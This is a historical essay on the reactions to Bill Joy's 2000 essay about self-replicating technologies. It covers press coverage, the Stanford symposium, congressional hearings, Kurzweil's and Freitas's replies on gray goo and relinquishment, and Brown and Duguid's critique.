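Markoff focused on the danger that individuals or small groups could cause a catastrophe, and he treated self-replication as central to Joy's warning. He also asked other technologists for comment. Nathan Myhrvold, who was on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that people had always made apocalyptic predictions because change frightened them, and that they usually claimed the next technology was the one that was different. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of Joy, but it doesn't show that he was wrong, because nobody would be alive to record a prediction of human extinction that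 came true.

Joy told Markoff he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. He also had to explain why *Fortune* had just published his cheerful cover story, "Digital Wonders", dated 6 March. He said the story dealt with the computer industry's short-term issues, while the *Wired* essay was about long-term forces.

Markoff mentioned Kaczynski well down the article, after explaining the three technologies. The next day, The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) left Kaczynski out. The report was apparently a wire story, since Reuters carried almost the same text. It used some of Joy's most dramatic lines, including "no plan, no control, no brakes", and made his fears sound even worse. Joy had warned of a plague that kills people selectively, but the report described plagues that could "literally wipe out the natural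 world".

The reporter also collected reactions from executives at a technology conference in Arizona. Steve Kirsch, the founder of the search company Infoseek, complained that some research, such as work on embryonic stem cells, was moving too slowly. Steve Larsen of Net Perceptions, a software company, thought Joy was "right on the mark" in saying that technologists fail to study the long-range effects of what they build.

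These reports do not suggest that the whole press was obsessed with the Unabomber. The Register wondered on 17 March whether the sensationalists it complained about were really Sun's business rivals. But people did remember the Kaczynski quotation. A man who heard Joy speak two weeks later recalled the essay as the one that had stunned people by quoting Kaczynski. In June, a critic on a mailing list wrote of "Joy's (and the Unabomber's) forebodings".

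The Register's writer recommended the essay but doubted that a robotic world was possible in his readers' lifetimes. He speculated that the poor record of artificial intelligence might point to a law of nature, like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, that no machine could be more intelligent than its inventor. Deep Blue had already made this doubtful, at least for narrow tasks, by beating Kasparov at chess, which none of its programmers could have done.

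Robert Sawyer, a Canadian science-fiction novelist, responded to Joy in *The Globe and Mail* on 16 March. Sawyer (2015), in *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, called Joy's essay an "antitechnology manifesto", but he seems to have agreed with part of it. A reader who commented on that post understood him to share Joy's fear of artificial intelligence, and recalled Sawyer's example of the organization in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* that polices intelligent machines. Sawyer did not dispute the summary, and said he still thought conscious machines could threaten human existence, but not that they necessarily would.

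Some of the early hostility was about freedom. On 15 March, Peter Trei of RSA Security, a computer security company, urged people to take the essay seriously because Joy was no crank and had "reputation capital to burn". He headed his message *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, and McCullagh (2000) forwarded it under that title to a mailing list about politics and technology. In *Joy to the World*, the columnist Virginia Postrel mocked the magazine's "hype machine" and said Joy was as "earnest and elitist as a Harvard professor".

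Dixon reported that by October people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The comparison is odd, because Einstein warned that Germany might build a bomb and urged the American government to speed up research, whereas Joy wanted some research to stop.

### Colleagues and readers

Joy sent the essay to several hundred vice-presidents, directors and people of similar rank at Sun. He told Salon's interviewer in *Killjoy* (2000) that about 25 had replied, all in support. He acknowledged that others might have disliked it and kept quiet, though he thought that was unlikely at a company where people questioned everything. More than nine out of ten apparently did not reply. This fits a report from *Wired*'s news site, cited by the interviewer, that Silicon Valley had paid little attention.

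In the same interview, published on 10 April, Joy said he was not worried about commercial companies. Managing many companies with dangerous technology would be difficult but "not inconceivable", whereas nobody could manage a world in which every person had it. He suggested a patent that would protect a company's work on a virus without being published. Then he saw the problem, which is that people could break such a patent without being allowed to read it, and said it sounded like Kafka. (Later that year he told Walker that business worried him more.)

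*Wired* printed replies from 85 readers over about ten pages of its July issue. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list reader who disliked the essay reported that most of the replies were generally favourable. He had expected readers to "rake Joy over the coals" and was disappointed, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the support. But editors chose the letters, and people who found the essay dull presumably didn't write in, so the letters are a poor guide to what readers in general thought.

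Many of the writers praised Joy for raising the subject but did not endorse his remedy. The novelist Bruce Sterling was pleased to see an "ubergeek" speak publicly about a moral crisis. Tim O'Reilly, who ran a publishing company for programmers, wished Joy's words would move political leaders. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy differed only over how broad relinquishment should be.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that giving up a technology was probably a bad idea if enforcing the ban required somebody to keep it. For example, if only inspectors with their own assemblers could detect illegal ones, the ban would give the inspectors a monopoly on the most dangerous machines in the world. Joy's call for verification on an unprecedented scale doesn't address this problem.

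Davies (2000), a graduate student in robotics, made the most useful short criticism in *Letters to the Editor*. He pointed out that much advanced research on artificial intelligence did not use the full power of existing computers, and he thought the bottleneck was understanding how intelligence works. If he was right, the millionfold gain in computing power that Joy expected by 2030 would not by itself produce a thinking robot.

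### The Stanford symposium

On Saturday 1 April, Joy argued his case in front of several of the people he had written about, at a Stanford University symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organized it. Judging by the webcast notice reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the publication of Kurzweil's and Moravec's books in 1999 prompted the symposium. Joy's essay was not the reason for the event, though it probably helped fill the hall.

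Two people in the audience wrote accounts soon afterwards. One, *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, appeared on Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers. The other, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, is dated 5 April and appeared on the Ceptual Institute's website. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* and one of the speakers, called the second account "a worthy report", according to the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), but its numbers are unreliable. In it, Moravec says that robots need about 1,000 million instructions a second to match living things, whereas *Robot* gives a figure 100,000 times higher for human performance. Moravec may have been talking about simpler animals.

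Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel with people who thought intelligent machines were possible. Kurzweil spoke first and gave his usual case for faster chips and brain scanning. Joy said that he also expected computers and nanotechnology to keep advancing, and that this was why he was afraid. He argued that free information has great value but that people must still "avoid the democratization of evil", as the Romans had seen that applying a just law rigidly could be unjust. The Slashdot writer found him extremely compelling but could not tell what form restraint should take.

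Moravec looked forward to robots that would clean houses, teach and perform medical miracles. Salon reported that he also saw future machines as a higher form of evolution that people should be proud to create, even if the machines wiped people out. Joy replied in the Salon interview that human evolution had long been cultural rather than genetic, and that people had deliberately designed constitutions and welfare systems to protect themselves from a purely Darwinian struggle. He argued that they could make the same kind of choice about robots. This is a good reply to the idea that people must accept whatever evolution brings, though it doesn't show that they could enforce their choice against competitors.

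John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, attacked the timetable. He said that software had not followed Moore's law. According to the Slashdot account, he gave the example of the board game Go, which he said had about 10³⁰ times as many positions as chess. A computer that played Go by checking positions would need 100 doublings in speed to make up that difference, which would take 150 years at one doubling every 18 months. (The true ratio of positions is far larger.) Faster chips were therefore not enough, and progress would depend on better methods. Holland added that predictions thirty years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them.

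He then asked Joy how much operating systems had improved in thirty years. Joy replied that "the function of an operating system is fixed", a weak answer given that he had spent two decades complaining about unreliable software. John Koza, who had developed a way of evolving computer programs, also thought a mind would take much more computing power than anyone had.

Joy's sharpest exchange was with Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher. Merkle wanted more research on whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders, and Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured. Merkle said he was not sure. The Slashdot writer found the answer embarrassing, but several readers thought it was honest. One of them, who had been in the hall, described a show of hands that the speakers asked for. About half the audience thought nanotechnology favoured offence and about a third thought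 it favoured defence. More than two-thirds, including some who had already chosen a side, then agreed with Merkle that the question needed more study.

The speeches by Kelly and the astronomer Frank Drake had less to do with Joy. Kelly recalled in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100* that he had gone through the question word by word, starting from the end, and measured the time to 2100 in human generations of 25 years. Drake talked about the search for intelligent life on other planets.

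Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all software and hardware development because it might harm the world. The Ceptual Institute's reporter recalled that everyone laughed while Joy sat looking hurt. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every line of research at full speed was probably naive.

Reports differ on whose side the audience took. Salon put the audience at about 1,000 and thought that most of them liked Joy's call for limits, though his fellow scientists did not. The Ceptual Institute's reporter estimated 700 to 800 people and felt that they leaned towards Merkle, but saw people surround Joy in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards.

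Nine days later, Salon published Joy's claim that "there isn't much dispute" about his analysis of the problem, although he had just heard Holland dispute one of its main premises. Raj Reddy, who had succeeded Joy as co-chairman of the presidential committee, rejected the forecasts outright at another meeting. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* quotes him as doubting that society would "invest billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities".

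### From the essay to Washington

On 28 and 29 September 2000, six months after Joy's essay appeared, the National Science Foundation held a workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology. Roco and Bainbridge (2005), who edited its report, called it the first significant effort of its kind. Officials had been preparing a national nanotechnology programme since 1997 and treated a study of its social effects as part of that work, so the timing does not show that Joy's essay led to the workshop.

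The American Association for the Advancement of Science later reprinted Joy's essay in its policy yearbook, along with several replies and a paper that Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had given at the workshop, the Foresight Institute reported. The yearbook's editors evidently saw these as part of one debate. Crow and Sarewitz concluded that society should prepare for the changes and manage them, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*. They did not ask anyone to give up research.

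In May 2001 Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, said that officials looked to the people raising concerns so that they could address the issues sooner. The Foresight Institute reported the remark in *Societal impacts of nanotech examined in Technology Review*. Roco may have had Joy in mind, but he didn't name him there. A National Academy of Sciences review found that the foundation had invited research on social implications in the 2001 budget year but received few proposals and funded none.

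The clearest evidence of the essay's influence comes from a congressional hearing on 9 April 2003. In the background paper printed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the House Committee on Science wrote that many experts had dismissed Joy's essay as science fiction, but that it "did energize a debate", and that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public. *Prey* may also have affected how the committee remembered the essay, which it summarized as a warning about intelligent, self-replicating nanoscale robots. The villains in *Prey* are robots of this kind, but Joy had described intelligent robots and runaway assemblers as separate dangers.

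The committee was considering H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology and to require research on its social and ethical effects. Its chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called gray goo "the most extravagant fear" and said he did not share it, but he worried that the debate itself might turn into gray goo. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, was more concerned that tiny particles might be toxic, and warned scientists against telling the public "Trust us. It is safe."

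Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute testified, but Joy did not. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) argued that people had a moral duty to keep pursuing knowledge because so much suffering remained. Winner (2003), a political theorist, wrote afterwards that he had been the only witness to question the basic case for funding nanotechnology. According to a newspaper report he reproduced, the experts told the panel that nobody could stall the technology because scientists around the world were working on it. So Joy had helped bring the subject before Congress, but his remedy had little support there.

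President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It required a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, including the topic of self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. This is close to Joy's fear of gray goo, but Drexler had written about the same danger in 1986 and the Foresight Institute had discussed it for years, so Joy cannot take sole credit for the wording. Winner has a stronger claim to have changed the law, because he had recommended that panels of ordinary citizens assess new technology, and the act names citizens' panels as one way to consult the public.

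Joy's influence on campaigners is harder to establish. A paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) says that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had "joined Joy" in calling for a moratorium. This means they took a similar position, but not necessarily that he persuaded them. At the April hearing, Representative Nick Smith complained about groups that called nanotechnology "the next asbestos" and wanted to stop all research on it. He did not name the groups or connect them with Joy, and their slogan suggests that they feared harm like the lung damage caused by inhaling asbestos fibres, rather than the self-replication that worried Joy.

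## Replies that accepted the danger and rejected relinquishment

Some of Joy's critics had worried about self-replicating machines for years before he did. They agreed the danger was real but thought giving up whole fields of research would make it worse. Ray Kurzweil made the fullest case for this view, and nanotechnology researchers supplied most of the engineering arguments.

### Kurzweil's case against broad relinquishment

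Kurzweil often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, an article for *Interactive Week*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-replicating nanomachines were at least ten years away and probably more than twenty. In his exchange with Dertouzos, he added that machines need not be very intelligent to be dangerous, since software viruses already copied themselves and did damage.

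Kurzweil's main objection to relinquishment was that it would deny treatments to sick people. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he expected great progress against cancer. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology. Joy had not proposed anything so sweeping, but he had never listed what he wanted to give up, so Kurzweil argued against the broadest version of the proposal.

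Kurzweil also doubted that anyone could stop a whole field. He saw nanotechnology as the end point of a long trend towards smaller parts in every industry, with many unconnected projects contributing for different reasons. He thought a country that dropped out would commit "economic suicide". In his 2003 testimony to Congress, he said that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt such progress. Even then, he expected the work to continue underground, and only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

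The Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew in secret after the 1972 treaty, supports him on this last point. But that programme had a superpower's budget. Scientists in a hidden laboratory usually have less money and fewer colleagues, so a ban may slow their work as well as conceal it. Terrorists who depend on published research would also have less to copy if everyone else stopped publishing it. Kurzweil's argument depends on how much they could achieve by themselves, which he did not estimate.

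Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski to show how hard it is to separate good technology from bad. Kaczynski had argued that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology without the rest. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks were entangled, though he thought the benefits were much greater. This is a difficulty for his own proposal, which requires people to separate the two at a finer scale, but it isn't a contradiction, since a country can have a chemical industry without making nerve gas. The separation gets harder when the same experiment serves both good and harmful purposes.

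### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil called his alternative "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which people would give up particular dangerous applications and continue with the rest of the field. He took his main example from safety guidelines that the Foresight Institute was drafting for nanotechnology.

The guidelines came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay appeared. The Foresight Institute lists Drexler, Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds among the participants. The most relevant rule in a draft from June 2000 was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate "in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

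An engineer could meet this rule by making the machines depend on an artificial fuel or some other ingredient rare in nature, as Drexler had long recommended. A replicator that escaped from its tank would then run out of the ingredient and stop, even if it were surrounded by wood or grass.

Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would instead remove the instructions from each machine, which would have arms and tools but no blueprint of itself. A central computer would send the instructions one step at a time, and a machine that lost the signal could not build anything. Kurzweil suggested banning any self-replicating device that carried its own code.

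These protections work well against accidents but are much weaker against someone who wants to cause harm, because an attacker can choose a common fuel or put the blueprint on board. They also cover the danger that Kurzweil considered more distant. He acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where every cell carries its own DNA, though he hoped that nanotechnology might one day replace DNA with something safer. In 2000, obeying the guidelines required no sacrifice, since nobody could build the machines they prohibited. Giving up a line of virus research would have been a much better test of whether scientists would accept fine-grained limits.

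Kurzweil wanted other protections too, including regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in telephone conversations, and he expected a hard struggle to balance privacy against safety. His plan would therefore also restrict freedom, though presumably less than the total ban he opposed.

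### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil cited the computer virus, a self-replicating program that had not existed a few decades earlier, as evidence that defences could work. When viruses first appeared, people worried that more sophisticated ones might destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded with antivirus software, and Kurzweil estimated the remaining damage at well under 0.1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

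Joy replied, in effect, that a biological or mechanical replicator does physical damage before anyone has a patch. When a computer virus wipes a disk, the owner can restore the files from a backup, and an antivirus company can send a cure over the same network, often to millions of machines at once. People can't be restored from backups, and new vaccines arrive slowly. If infections double every three days, one case becomes a billion in 90 days unless something slows the spread. A vaccine that takes a year would come too late for most of those people.

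Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses are not lethal, and thought this strengthened his case. Because these viruses rarely kill anyone, many people are willing to release them and the authorities are fairly relaxed. A lethal replicator would attract fewer pranksters and provoke a much stronger response. He was probably right about the pranksters, but fear cannot speed up every step in making a vaccine. People defending computers also get help that people fighting a plague would not. Robert Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cite the journalist Clive Thompson's report that some virus writers immediately email a new virus to antivirus companies so they can block it if someone else releases it.

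Another problem is that Kurzweil measures success by comparing total damage with total benefit. That makes sense when the losses are many and small, because people can absorb them and learn from each one. It is little help in judging the risk of a disaster that might happen only once, because a technology could do far more good than harm for thirty years and then kill everyone.

### How fast could gray goo spread?

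Freitas published the first detailed calculation of the limits on gray goo in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment. The paper cites Joy's essay among the discussions that had made such an analysis necessary. Freitas had an interest in the result, because he worked for Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers, but he published his assumptions so anyone could check them.

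He began by ignoring most of the obstacles. The smallest replicator he thought plausible had about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than the machine in Drexler's example. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, of which 23 percent is carbon. If replicators made mostly of carbon used all of it, their mass would grow by a factor of

1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg ≈ 7 × 10³² ≈ 2¹⁰⁹.

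At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take about three hours.

Machines drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. But an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes, so distance protects mainly against accidents.

Heat is a much tougher limit. Breaking up living matter and rebuilding it as machinery releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by growing warmer and radiating more into space. Freitas estimated how long the last doubling must take to keep the planet below a given temperature:

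t = E ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

Here t is the time in seconds, E is the heat released in joules and T is the average surface temperature in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates, and the second is the heat it receives from the sun. Freitas assumed that replicators would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built, but he also considered a more efficient machine that gave off 0.1 megajoules per kilogram.

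| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming in his model) | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100°C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Fast replicators would therefore be hard to hide, because they would heat up and satellites could spot them. Any that worked fast enough to boil water would start to ruin their own food. Freitas thought that 4°C of warming was near what climate scientists would notice at once, so he concluded that people would have about 20 months to respond. Replicators that stayed cooler would take many years, and very slow ones might not keep up with the regrowth of plants.

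Freitas's estimate of 20 months looks about ten times too long by his own figures. He used 5 × 10²³ joules for the heat of the last doubling, but elsewhere in the paper he calculated that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules. Half of that would be released before the last doubling began. Releasing the remaining 5 × 10²² joules would take about two months at the same warming. That is still far longer than three hours, so his general point holds, but defenders would have much less time than he estimated.

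Freitas's conclusion also depends on the replicators wasting energy. Drexler thought that a figure of 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, and at that efficiency the replicators could complete their last doubling within a day without much warming. Freitas replied that nobody knew how to design such a machine, and that even plants, after eons of evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

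### Dust, and deliberate attacks

The worst case for defenders in Freitas's paper was "gray dust", a cloud of airborne replicators that took carbon from the air and power from the sun. If the machines were about half a micron across, the cloud would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days, which instruments of the time could detect, and all of it after two days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. The clean-up he proposed, a fleet of tiny robots dragging an extremely fine mesh net through the atmosphere, would need 24 hours for one sweep. Even detecting the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final mass would give only about 14 hours' warning.

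Freitas pointed out that the dust would cut off its own power once it blocked the sun, so it would stop growing exponentially and the defending robots could catch up. Still, defenders could win only if they had built their fleet in advance, and it would weigh about 88,000 tonnes, spread over a million launch sites.

He also imagined an attacker whose replicators multiplied quietly and then switched to killing. He estimated that about 40 grams of machines could destroy enough tissue to kill a person in one second. At that rate, killing the six billion people alive in 2000 would take roughly 250,000 tonnes. In his example of a planet warmed to 27°C, heat begins to slow the replicators only when their total weight reaches about 50 million tonnes, 200 times as much. The heat limit therefore protects the biosphere from machines that would consume all of it, but an attacker could kill everyone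 long before reaching that limit.

Freitas's answer was surveillance far more extensive than Joy's inspections. He calculated that 100 billion microscopic monitors in each person could check every cell once a day. He also calculated that some 10²¹ monitors, with a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres, could check every cell of every plant and animal about once a year.

In late 2000 Joy called such a shield "outlandishly dangerous", according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Freitas had partly addressed the problem by preferring defensive robots that could not copy themselves, so they could not multiply out of control. But even without replicating, machines that enter the cells of every living thing could do immense harm if they malfunctioned or an enemy took control of them.

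In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list message, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, though he had "a number of concerns". *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* predicted that countries would use nanotechnology to build better fighter jets and then huge numbers of nuclear weapons before anyone could threaten the biosphere. On that view, there might be no safe path to nanotechnology even if Freitas was right in every detail.

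### Factories without free-living replicators

Chris Phoenix and Drexler proposed a simpler way to avoid gray goo, which was never to build anything like it. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (*Nanotechnology*, 2004), they argued that molecular manufacturing did not need small, self-sufficient machines that copied themselves. A desktop factory could use fixed, specialized tools, with conveyor belts carrying parts between them. It could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still double repeatedly, but it could not move about, consume natural materials or evolve through small mutations.

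The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, explained how far this is from gray goo. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, the Center lists five abilities that a free-living replicator would have to combine in one tiny package:

- moving through the environment;
- keeping out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- carrying and reading a complete blueprint;
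- breaking down whatever it found into simple raw materials;
- building new machines from those materials.

The small parts of a nanofactory need only the last of these, and a part removed from the factory would do nothing. The Center concluded that there was no risk of making gray goo by accident. Someone could still build it deliberately, and the Center worried about blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists.

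If Phoenix and Drexler were right that factories are also more efficient, a company would have no commercial reason to make the dangerous kind of machine. That makes a ban much easier to accept, and they said governments "can and should" prohibit such machines. Their argument is a strong answer to Joy's fear of a laboratory accident but not to his fear of small groups, because a desktop factory that could make almost anything would let its owner make weapons from a downloaded design. Phoenix and Drexler recognized this and considered arms control the more urgent problem, because they thought new weapons would be easier to build than gray goo and more likely to attract money.

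In 2004 Drexler said, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'." He believed that it had stirred up public fears that got in the way of ordinary nanotechnology research. His regret is understandable, but Joy had not misread him. Drexler had warned in 1986 that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". He later changed his mind about what manufacturers would need to build, but by then his original warning was much better known than the correction.

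### More and Toth-Fejel

The philosopher Max More objected to relinquishment on moral and practical grounds. He led the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted people to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. Relinquishment likewise looks like an easy choice if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the chance of extinction. More thought the sacrifice would be great, because disease and ageing would go on killing people, and that relinquishment's chance of success was "practically zero".

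More also wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve humanity's chances of survival, because mere survival was not enough for him. Few people worried about extinction will find this persuasive, since the search for knowledge and the fight against ageing would also end if everyone died.

The reply by Max More was more useful on the weakness of fine-grained relinquishment, a policy he supported. He warned that "less cautious or less benevolent developers" would refuse to follow even narrow rules, so he concluded that open societies should speed up their research to defend themselves. But his priorities were almost the reverse of Kurzweil's. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence, so he did not discuss it, though it was the field where attackers already had something that copied itself.

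*Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000) is by an engineer whose master's thesis dealt with self-replicating systems. He had been depressed for months after reading *Engines of Creation*, and recovered partly because researchers found gray goo harder to design than they first imagined. He wrote that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one.

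Toth-Fejel also thought engineers could make mutation impossible by giving a replicator something like four-stranded DNA. The extra strands would be spare copies of its instructions, and the replicator could compare the copies and stop reproducing if they differed. If a particular error occurs once in a billion copyings, the chance that it appears independently in two copies is one in a billion billion. Mutation would therefore not be strictly impossible, but a safe replicator would be very unlikely to evolve into a dangerous one. A person could still rewrite all the copies.

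He also rejected the premise in Kaczynski's passage that people become "superfluous" when nobody needs their work, since he believed human beings have value simply because they exist. That is a good reason for an elite not to kill everyone else, but a ruthless elite might not accept it. He was only moderately optimistic: "Most likely, we'll muddle through with only a few major catastrophes."

### Where they part from Joy

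Nearly all these writers accepted some form of relinquishment. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with nonbiological replicators that could forage for themselves. The writers differed from Joy over whether defence could keep pace with attack and whether a narrow ban could hold while the underlying knowledge spread.

The critics' case for defence is much stronger for gray goo than for disease. Heat would slow a machine that tried to eat the biosphere, and defenders might notice it in time. Heat will not slow an epidemic, because a virus needs to convert only a little of each victim's body into copies of itself. The critics' strongest argument is that defenders who have done no research will be worse off when an attack comes. Joy could answer that the same research gives attackers new methods, and neither side showed which effect would be larger.

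On enforcement, Freitas and Merkle pointed out that governments already regulate technologies by risk. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals may handle large fireworks, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a few countries. They admitted that criminals and rogue states still obtain banned technologies, and relied on monitoring and prepared defences to deal with them. These examples are less helpful for replicators, which, unlike fireworks, could keep copying themselves after being stolen.

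They also quoted Reynolds on a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. He blamed the law for German missiles later falling on London "rather than the other way around". This is weak evidence, because the German army paid for its rocket programme and the law did not stop the British government from paying for one.

The sociologist James Hughes wanted institutions that could monitor, regulate and respond to new technologies worldwide. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credited Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions were settled, the kind of broad ban Kurzweil had argued against.

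A narrow ban is easier to accept than a broad one but can be harder to police. If a country bans all work on a virus, an inspector who finds the virus in a freezer has found a violation. If it bans only experiments that make the virus deadlier, the inspector has to work out what the scientists were trying to do.

Virus-writing software is a discouraging example of what happens as knowledge spreads. In early 2004 Thompson visited an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator on his website. Thompson typed in a name, ticked a few boxes to choose the damage, and had a working malicious program without understanding how it worked. The generator displayed a warning that spreading the result was illegal.

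Freitas's moratorium would have allowed computer simulations of replicators, which he called "essential preparatory work" for defence. But Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of some knowledge itself. Kurzweil moved closer to Joy's position in 2005, when they jointly objected to the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. Governments can allow the simulations and police the laboratories if building a replicator remains difficult after someone has designed it. But if building one becomes as easy as using Thompson's virus generator, anyone with a tested design will have little left to do to make a weapon.

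## Replies that disputed the danger

Other critics thought Joy was wrong about the danger itself, but for different reasons. Two writers on technology said he had left society out of his account. Two computer scientists doubted that faster chips would produce clever machines, and a Nobel Prize-winning chemist said nobody would ever build an assembler.

### Brown and Duguid on the missing society

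John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid published their first reply to Joy in April 2000, a month after his essay. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of PARC, its research centre in Palo Alto, and Duguid was a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) compared Joy to the futurists of the 1950s who had promised a nuclear power plant in every home. Those futurists had reasoned, plausibly, that innovation would make reactors smaller and cheaper, factories would mass-produce them, and soon everyone would own one.

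Brown and Duguid's longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), traced the idea back to 1940, when R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told magazine readers that uranium-235 would heat and light their houses. He predicted that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car, though the family would prefer its nuclear rocket for most journeys. Langer admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but he thought only "difficulties of detail" remained. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100 by then.

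Brown and Duguid blamed such mistakes on tunnel vision. The forecasters looked only at the technology and overlooked how protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island slowed it down. Joy had written that people were entering the new century with no brakes, and Brown and Duguid thought he saw none because his view was just as narrow.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. Oppenheimer wrote in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars and aeroplanes, so a good physicist could reject part of the forecast before any protests. Reactors are also easy to regulate because they are large, expensive and need uranium. Joy feared technologies that would need only knowledge, which would leave regulators much less to control.

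Brown and Duguid's best evidence came from genetic engineering. In the late 1990s the big agricultural companies seemed unstoppable. Then consumers boycotted modified food, protesters in India attacked companies that sold engineered seeds, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, but the crops StarLink contaminated were costing the company hundreds of millions.

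This is a good reply to Joy's claim that nobody could control the pace of commercial development, and it concerns the same industry he had complained about. It is a much weaker reply to the danger of an engineered plague, because a boycott cannot stop a virus. StarLink also illustrates part of what Joy feared, because the corn had already got into other crops by the time people acted. That delay was tolerable because the corn was not deadly.

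On nanotechnology, Brown and Duguid had inside knowledge, since Merkle and Drexler had worked with them at PARC. Simulations there had convinced them that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had a detailed route from a simulation to a working device. They thought useful systems were "probably decades away". Joy's estimate was not very far from theirs, since he expected the breakthrough within 20 years, but Brown and Duguid saw no reason for alarm yet. They advised planners to consult the public early, which the biotechnology companies had failed to do.

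Brown and Duguid were most dismissive about robots. They saw software agents as complements to people rather than rivals, because the agents were good at gathering and sorting data but bad at anything that required judgement. They argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They joked that artificial life would not threaten society until it could sing in a choir, join a union or "survive a committee meeting". In September 2000, experts at an MIT conference on humanoid robots collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

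This part of the case has held up worst. Even in 2000 it did not rebut Kaczynski's argument about dependence, because people can hand decisions to a machine that has no social life. The experts' answer was good evidence about the robots they were building, but the question was about what would "eventually" happen, and they knew much less about that.

### Counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million"

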